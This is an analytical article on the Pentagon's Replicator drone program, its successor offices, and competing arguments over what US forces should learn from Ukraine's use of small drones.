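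Jensen and Kahn disagreed less than it seems, because they were discussing different risks. Jensen's historical examples suggest that swarms can win battles. Kahn doubted that the Pentagon could buy and field the machines in time. Jensen's examples don't address that doubt, and he explicitly set "bureaucratic challenges" aside.

Jensen also had concerns, starting with communications. He thought a swarm should usually strike second, after decoys and cheap munitions had provoked the enemy into revealing its defenses. Commanders would then redirect the remaining drones into the gaps, which requires a network that moves data quickly between services and allies. Without one, Jensen wrote, Replicator's swarms would be little more than an overpriced "creeping barrage", an artillery bombardment that advances on a fixed plan.

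Distance was another problem. Computing has become much cheaper, but the energy needed to carry a small weapon a long way has not, so Jensen wanted forward bases and "motherships", such as cargo planes that release drones near the target. He also expected industry to offer high-end drones, each built for a single mission, unless the Pentagon insisted on open software and interchangeable payloads.

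Kumar said that her team at DIU had spent much of its money on software because thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to coordinate them all. But the Pentagon was still testing that software in August 2025, the month of the deadline. The drones' range was also unresolved. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might want to ask about it, and about whether the drones could cope with bad weather in the Pacific.

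The Pentagon has not published enough prices to show whether industry pulled Replicator toward exquisite drones. As a rough estimate, if $1 billion had bought 5,000 systems and nothing else, the average price would have been $200,000, or 400 times the $500 that an FPV sortie cost Jajcay's team. Some of the money went to software, and a higher price was unavoidable because boats and drones for the Pacific have to travel much farther than an FPV. Still, the Pentagon's idea of a cheap drone was clearly very different from Ukraine's.

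### Hundreds or thousands?

The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2026 that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. It cited "one former defense official" and linked to the Brookings discussion, so the official was almost certainly T.S. Allen, an Army officer who ran the first phase of Replicator at DIU and left in June 2025.

Allen had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He told the Brookings audience that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left and had put thousands more on contract, which were "still rolling off the assembly line". He called this a win and "sort of mission accomplished".

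The disagreement is partly about whether to count deliveries or contracts. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, said the goal was to "procure" thousands of drones, which signed contracts might satisfy. But Hicks had promised to field them, which requires delivery. By her standard, the program was well short of its goal two months before the deadline, according to Allen's figures.

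They don't show where Replicator stood in August, since deliveries continued after Allen left. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough in time, and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. Replicator probably missed the deadline. Hicks and Sherman searched the public record for good news about the program and would surely have quoted an official who said it had succeeded on time. The closest they found was Hegseth's testimony in 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding thousands of systems.

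Kahn's warnings help explain why. In April 2025, four months before the deadline, Senator Roger Wicker wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million, only half the planned total. Congress passed a separate law in July that included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, but that was too late to produce many drones by August. Production was also slow. Kumar said DIU had deliberately bet on some new companies that might not produce hundreds or thousands of units in time, because it wanted to build up the industry.

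Hundreds of drones still made a difference to the units that got them. Allen described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over and a year later had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s. In exercises, they were among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing everything that needed fixing. Allen thought ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

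### More than drones?

Hicks and Sherman argue that Replicator "was never just about buying drones". In their view, it showed that the Pentagon could move quickly under existing laws, and its core has survived a change of president. They quote Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, answering a question about Replicator in December 2025 with a line from the comedy *Young Frankenstein*, "It's alive." They also estimate, from their knowledge of the budget, that the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had chosen.

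Replicator had a broader aim from the beginning. Kahn wrote in September 2023 that a repeatable method was arguably more important than the first few thousand drones. Hicks and Sherman are defending their own work and have reason to play down the missed target, but they didn't invent the broader aim afterward. It is much harder to show that Replicator caused the later spending. The war in Ukraine demonstrated the value of cheap drones every day, and Congress might well have paid for more of them anyway.

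David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan judged the program more harshly in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). They wrote that Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems and had focused on buying hardware, without working out how groups of autonomous machines would fight. They think commanders will have to set limits in advance, because jamming will cut them off from their machines. For example, a commander might let drones strike armored vehicles within a certain corridor but require human confirmation within 500 meters of a hospital or school. They warned that the US military would end up with "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare" if it continued without a joint doctrine for setting such limits and without training officers to set them.

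This is somewhat unfair to Replicator. According to Kumar, regional commands were in charge of working out how to use the systems, and Paparo said that his forces were exercising with them. But Jensen had called in 2023 for serious work on new ways of fighting, and two and a half years later the results were thin. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that less than 2 percent of autonomous warfare investment went to doctrine and integration. That figure proves little by itself, since writing doctrine costs far less than building drones. The same article also found no joint framework for commanding autonomous formations on a large scale, which is more worrying. Petraeus and Flanagan also objected that no major command had been given the job. According to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon has since begun setting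 up such a command, which it wants working by October 2027.

### Who runs it now?

When the two years ended, the Pentagon moved the first phase of Replicator from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. *The Wall Street Journal* gave delays as one reason, according to Hicks and Sherman.

In July 2026 that group and Task Force 401 came under a larger office, the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the office's director can decide whether a drone program advances, stop any system from reaching troops and order the services to shift money between programs. Large aircraft such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft stay with the services. The Pentagon's latest budget request included $53.6 billion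 for autonomous drone platforms, more than 100 times what Replicator was supposed to cost in a year.

The new office continues Replicator's work but abandons an important part of its method. Hicks had left the buying to the services because she and Sherman believed that earlier task forces run from the top had fielded weapons quickly but changed little in the services' own buying offices. Hegseth took the opposite approach weeks after their history came out, which weakens their claim that Replicator's approach survives.

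Central control may well deliver more equipment. The office sent over 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East in 2026 for about $782 million, according to a Pentagon statement in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). But more than 24,000 of these were defenses against drones, the focus of Replicator 2. The rest were just over 1,300 one-way attack drones and about 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. Three years earlier, Hicks had promised thousands of such machines to deter China, but these roughly 1,400 went to the Middle East.

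## What should US forces learn from Ukraine?

War on the Rocks contributors have given very different advice about small drones. Jajcay advises NATO armies to buy few or no first-person-view (FPV) drones, while two other contributors want American factories to be able to make 100 million drones a year.

### Mortars before drones

If a member of a NATO military asked whether to acquire FPV drones, Jajcay would "probably say no", whether the drones were controlled by radio or cable. He would first give troops well-trained mortar crews and plenty of ammunition. For the rare cases that need a precise strike, he would buy loitering munitions such as the Switchblade, which are easier to use, more resistant to jamming and better at night. They cost more, but he thought the extra quality was worth the price. He also warned that, since no army is about to give up artillery, one that adds FPVs has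 to run two supply chains that compete for resources.

Jajcay's cost argument depends on mortar shells being much cheaper than drones, which may not be true for American forces. *The Case for Treating Drones as Ammunition* (Griffiths and Ivas, 2025) puts both small drones and 120mm mortar rounds in the low thousands of dollars. If a shell costs as much as a drone, and the drone hits 43 percent of the time as Jajcay's did, the mortar is cheaper only if it needs no more than two shells per hit. His other reasons, that mortars still work in the dark, in bad weather and under jamming, don't depend on price.

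A more serious doubt comes from an exercise in Germany in April and May 2026, in which about 3,500 US soldiers, mostly from an armored brigade, faced an opposing force that included Ukrainian drone operators. The Ukrainians clearly outperformed them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, by Michael Horowitz. He was not surprised, because the Ukrainians had more than four years of practice and the Americans had never met an enemy who flew drones so persistently. Yet the training center that hosted the exercise has used drones against visiting units since 2016, as a retired general recalled in Task & Purpose's *How far does the US military have to go to catch up*. The exercise suggests that an army with few small drones of its own will get too little practice at surviving an enemy's, though it doesn't show that FPVs are better than mortars.

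### Factories first

In *Factories First*, Feldmann and Keselman (2025) argue that production capacity matters most. Martin Feldmann is a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Gene Keselman teaches at MIT and spent 25 years as an Air Force officer. They calculate that Chinese civilian manufacturers could retool in under a year to make a billion armed drones annually, using less than 5 percent of China's battery output. They also work out what the United States would need in order to do the same.

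Batteries are the "Achilles' heel" of American drone production. A billion drones would need about 0.25 terawatt-hours of lithium-ion capacity, or 250 watt-hours each. The authors expected the United States to have 0.8 terawatt-hours in 2026, so drones would take almost a third of it, mostly from electric cars. They consider circuit boards an even harder problem, because the American share of world production has fallen from 30 percent to about 4 percent. Cameras are an easier problem. Chinese suppliers sell suitable ones for under $10, and the authors think American plants that already make millions of car cameras could offer similar prices.

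They worry least about assembly. An FPV has about ten parts and a car about 30,000, so they estimate that assembling a billion drones would take roughly 1 percent of the car industry's assembly capacity. Their figures actually work out to just over 3 percent, which is still small.

They propose raising production to an annual rate of a million drones after 12 months and 100 million by the fifth year, and they want Congress to commit $25 billion to $30 billion over those five years. They also suggest that the government buy everything the factories make, but the money looks far too little for that. Even if all $30 billion went on the fifth year's 100 million drones, it would pay only $300 for each. The Pentagon expects prices in its current program to fall from $5,000 to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

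Feldmann and Keselman also answer critics who would rather invest in better defenses, such as lasers. They calculate that stopping a million drones on a 10-kilometer front would take about 278 one-megawatt lasers, each firing once a second. This implies an attack of 100 drones per meter of front within an hour, whereas Ukraine used about 200,000 drones a month along its entire front in 2025. Their simpler point, that firing a million-dollar missile at a $500 quadcopter makes no sense, is more persuasive.

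In Breaking Defense's *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine’s drone war*, Kathleen McInnis and Ollie Shepers reject the emphasis on production. They point to Russian sabotage of defense plants in Europe and argue that resilience matters at least as much as scale. In Ukraine, resilience has meant spreading production out and changing designs while under attack. Their company brings Ukrainian drone technology to American buyers, so they have an interest in the argument. Supply also seems to have been a bottleneck for the US in 2026. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that companies that had won the Pentagon's first drone competition were struggling to get parts.

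Obsolescence is a bigger problem for Feldmann and Keselman. If the enemy learns to counter a drone within weeks, a stockpile of millions may lose much of its value before anyone uses it. They propose modular software that can give the same hardware a new function. That would help with some changes, but a software update can't turn a radio-controlled drone into a fiber-optic one.

### Drones as ammunition

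In November 2025, Griffiths and Ivas, who command US Special Forces soldiers, proposed that the Army supply small drones through its ammunition system. They use the Javelin anti-tank missile to explain how this would work.

A Javelin has a reusable launcher, which soldiers maintain and must account for, and a missile, which they use up. Weeks before a live-fire exercise, a unit requests missiles by identification code. After the exercise, it records how many it fired and returns the leftovers and packaging. Each missile costs about $200,000, but nobody investigates where the fired ones went.

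Losing a drone, though it is much cheaper than a missile, has traditionally led to an investigation into lost property. Some soldiers were reluctant even to switch on small drones for this reason, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* (2025). Griffiths and Ivas propose treating the drone and its payload like the missile, and the controller like the launch unit. Units would order drones by role, such as reconnaissance or attack, instead of by brand. Manufacturers would get steadier orders, and soldiers would get more practice because they could risk crashing.

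One objection is that drones change much faster than missiles. A Javelin can sit in storage for years and still work against a tank, whereas a drone may be useless once the enemy learns to jam its radio. Griffiths and Ivas reasonably propose starting with small batches and improving them often. But they also want one standard controller that works with every drone the Army issues. That would make broken drones easy to replace, but it would also make it easier for an enemy to jam many drones at once unless the controller supported several kinds of radio link.

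This is the most modest of the proposals and the easiest to combine with the others. An army that followed Jajcay's advice, for example, could still supply its loitering munitions this way.

### Faster adaptation

In *Winning Time*, Oleksiy Honcharuk (2026) argues that how fast each side adapts decides the war. Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister, advised the first commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and built the team that created one of its brigades. He is not Vitaliy Goncharuk, the advocate of "true AI autonomy".

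He describes a "Time Domain", in which armies compete over the time between a new weapon's arrival at the front and the enemy's first effective countermeasure. He would judge every military decision by how much of this time it gains. A unit that updates its tactics and technology every six weeks can control how the fighting goes against one that updates once a year, though the slower side can keep fighting if it accepts heavy losses, as Russia does.

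Honcharuk's main evidence is that the Unmanned Systems Forces have about 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military personnel but accounted for roughly a third of Russian losses over the past year. That is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because drone crews also benefit from the infantry who hold the line and force Russian soldiers to advance in the open. Russia, supposedly the slower side, was also the first to use fiber-optic drones at scale. Honcharuk himself raises the objection that speed is a quality of any force and not a domain like land or sea. Whether speed counts as a domain matters less than his test, which is good but hard to apply in advance, because a buyer can't know how long the enemy will take to respond.

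### Is Ukraine a guide to a war with China?

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, argued in *America's Drone Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that Ukraine's lessons don't apply to a conflict with China, according to RUSI's listing of the article.

Distance is one reason for doubt. Jajcay's pilots worked up to 10 kilometers from their drones, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers across at its narrowest and Guam, the nearest large American base on US soil, is more than 2,500 kilometers from Taiwan. Jensen raised the problem of range in 2023. TWZ's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* (2025) also describes small drones as less likely to matter on a grand scale in the Pacific, though still potentially useful there. Another reason is that Salinas and LeVay attribute the drones' success to the static front, and a naval war would have no trench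 lines from which to fly them.

The range problem is much smaller for troops defending Taiwan, because an invasion fleet would have to come to them. Caitlin Lee of the American research organization RAND told Task & Purpose that small drones could help allies and partners "blunt an invasion" while the United States brought up more advanced weapons. But the defenders would need large stocks of drones beforehand, because China would try to stop supplies from reaching the island.

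In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, Curtis Buzzard (2026) says the lessons do extend to the Indo-Pacific. He led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine's forces and visited Ukraine more than 30 times in two years. He was especially struck by how quickly Ukrainian units and companies change their equipment, and he stresses that Russia is learning too. An ability to adapt would be useful in any theater, even if the drones themselves were not.

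James Andreasen (2026) warns in *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan* against dismissing Ukraine's experience. After living in Kyiv and watching how Ukrainians used drones, he concluded that the US Army would struggle in a similar fight. Horowitz makes a similar argument and adds that the 2026 fighting among the United States, Iran and Israel reinforced the importance of cheap, accurate weapons. That fighting took place over long distances, so it is stronger evidence for long-range drones than for FPVs.

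### What the Pentagon has done

On July 10, 2025, Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo that promised "low-cost, expendable drones" for every squad by the end of 2026, starting with combat units in the Indo-Pacific. Breaking Defense reported that the memo ordered every Army squad to be armed with one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026, which was September 30, but the memo doesn't mention the fiscal year or limit the order to the Army.

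The Army almost certainly missed the September date. Less than two weeks before that date, Army leaders told reporters they were still working to get drones to squads (Sampson, 2026, *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones to every squad*). The Army also looks unlikely to meet the end-of-December date. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, a series of competitions for one-way attack drones, was supposed to produce 30,000 drones between February and July. By mid-June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). The parts shortages came after that. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*).

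Putting cheap attack drones in every squad is the opposite of what Jajcay advised, and sending them first to the Pacific conflicts with the doubts about range. The memo partly met the ammunition proposal by telling the services to count drones of up to 55 pounds as consumables. But four months later Griffiths and Ivas wrote that units were still tracking drones like other gear and buying them with operating funds.

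The growing orders follow Feldmann and Keselman's advice to give industry a reliable customer, though on a much smaller scale. The whole program covers a little over 300,000 drones, less than a third of the yearly output they wanted factories to start with. More money may follow, as Hegseth is asking Congress for $50 billion to expand production of autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

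The Army has rejected one part of Ukraine's approach, the use of dedicated drone units. In August 2026 it confirmed that it was closing its Unmanned Assault Battalion, a 600-member unit in Europe that had spent less than a year applying lessons from Ukraine. Sampson reports that Army leaders said the unit was always temporary and that drones belong at every level. Pettyjohn's worry about separating drones from other weapons supports that position, while Honcharuk's experience is a reason to keep dedicated units. Ukraine has dedicated units and also uses drones throughout its forces. Horowitz thought the closure might have more to do with a new Army chief undoing his predecessor's work than with a loss of interest in drones.

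US forces also have LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone modeled on the Shahed, with a much longer range than FPVs. They first used it in combat in February 2026. The objection about distance is weaker against LUCAS, which is closer to the long-range weapons Horowitz has in mind. It is unclear how many the military has. The Pentagon's announcement, as carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), said the one-way attack drones it sent to the Middle East in 2026 were for "precision deep-strike mass" but did not name the models.

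Hegseth came closest to Honcharuk's position on September 30, 2026, when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," he said, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). He argued that what mattered was a system built to adapt. The command is meant to combine buying drones with using them, so that soldiers and engineers can improve them together. A four-star officer will lead it, and the services are creating new career paths for drone specialists. A small team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, but the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress. It doesn't plan to establish the command until October 1, 2027, by which time a Ukrainian unit on a six-week cycle would have updated its drones eight or nine times.

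Some of this work has already begun in Task Force Easy, which started inside the group that took over Replicator. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, said that US forces adapt to new technology more slowly than their enemies, and that the solution is "adaptation dominance" instead of just more drones. According to *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026), the task force is focusing first on one-way FPVs and how to improve them quickly. It will also develop tactics and help the Army's combat training centers evaluate new equipment, which should give American soldiers more of the practice they lacked in Germany.
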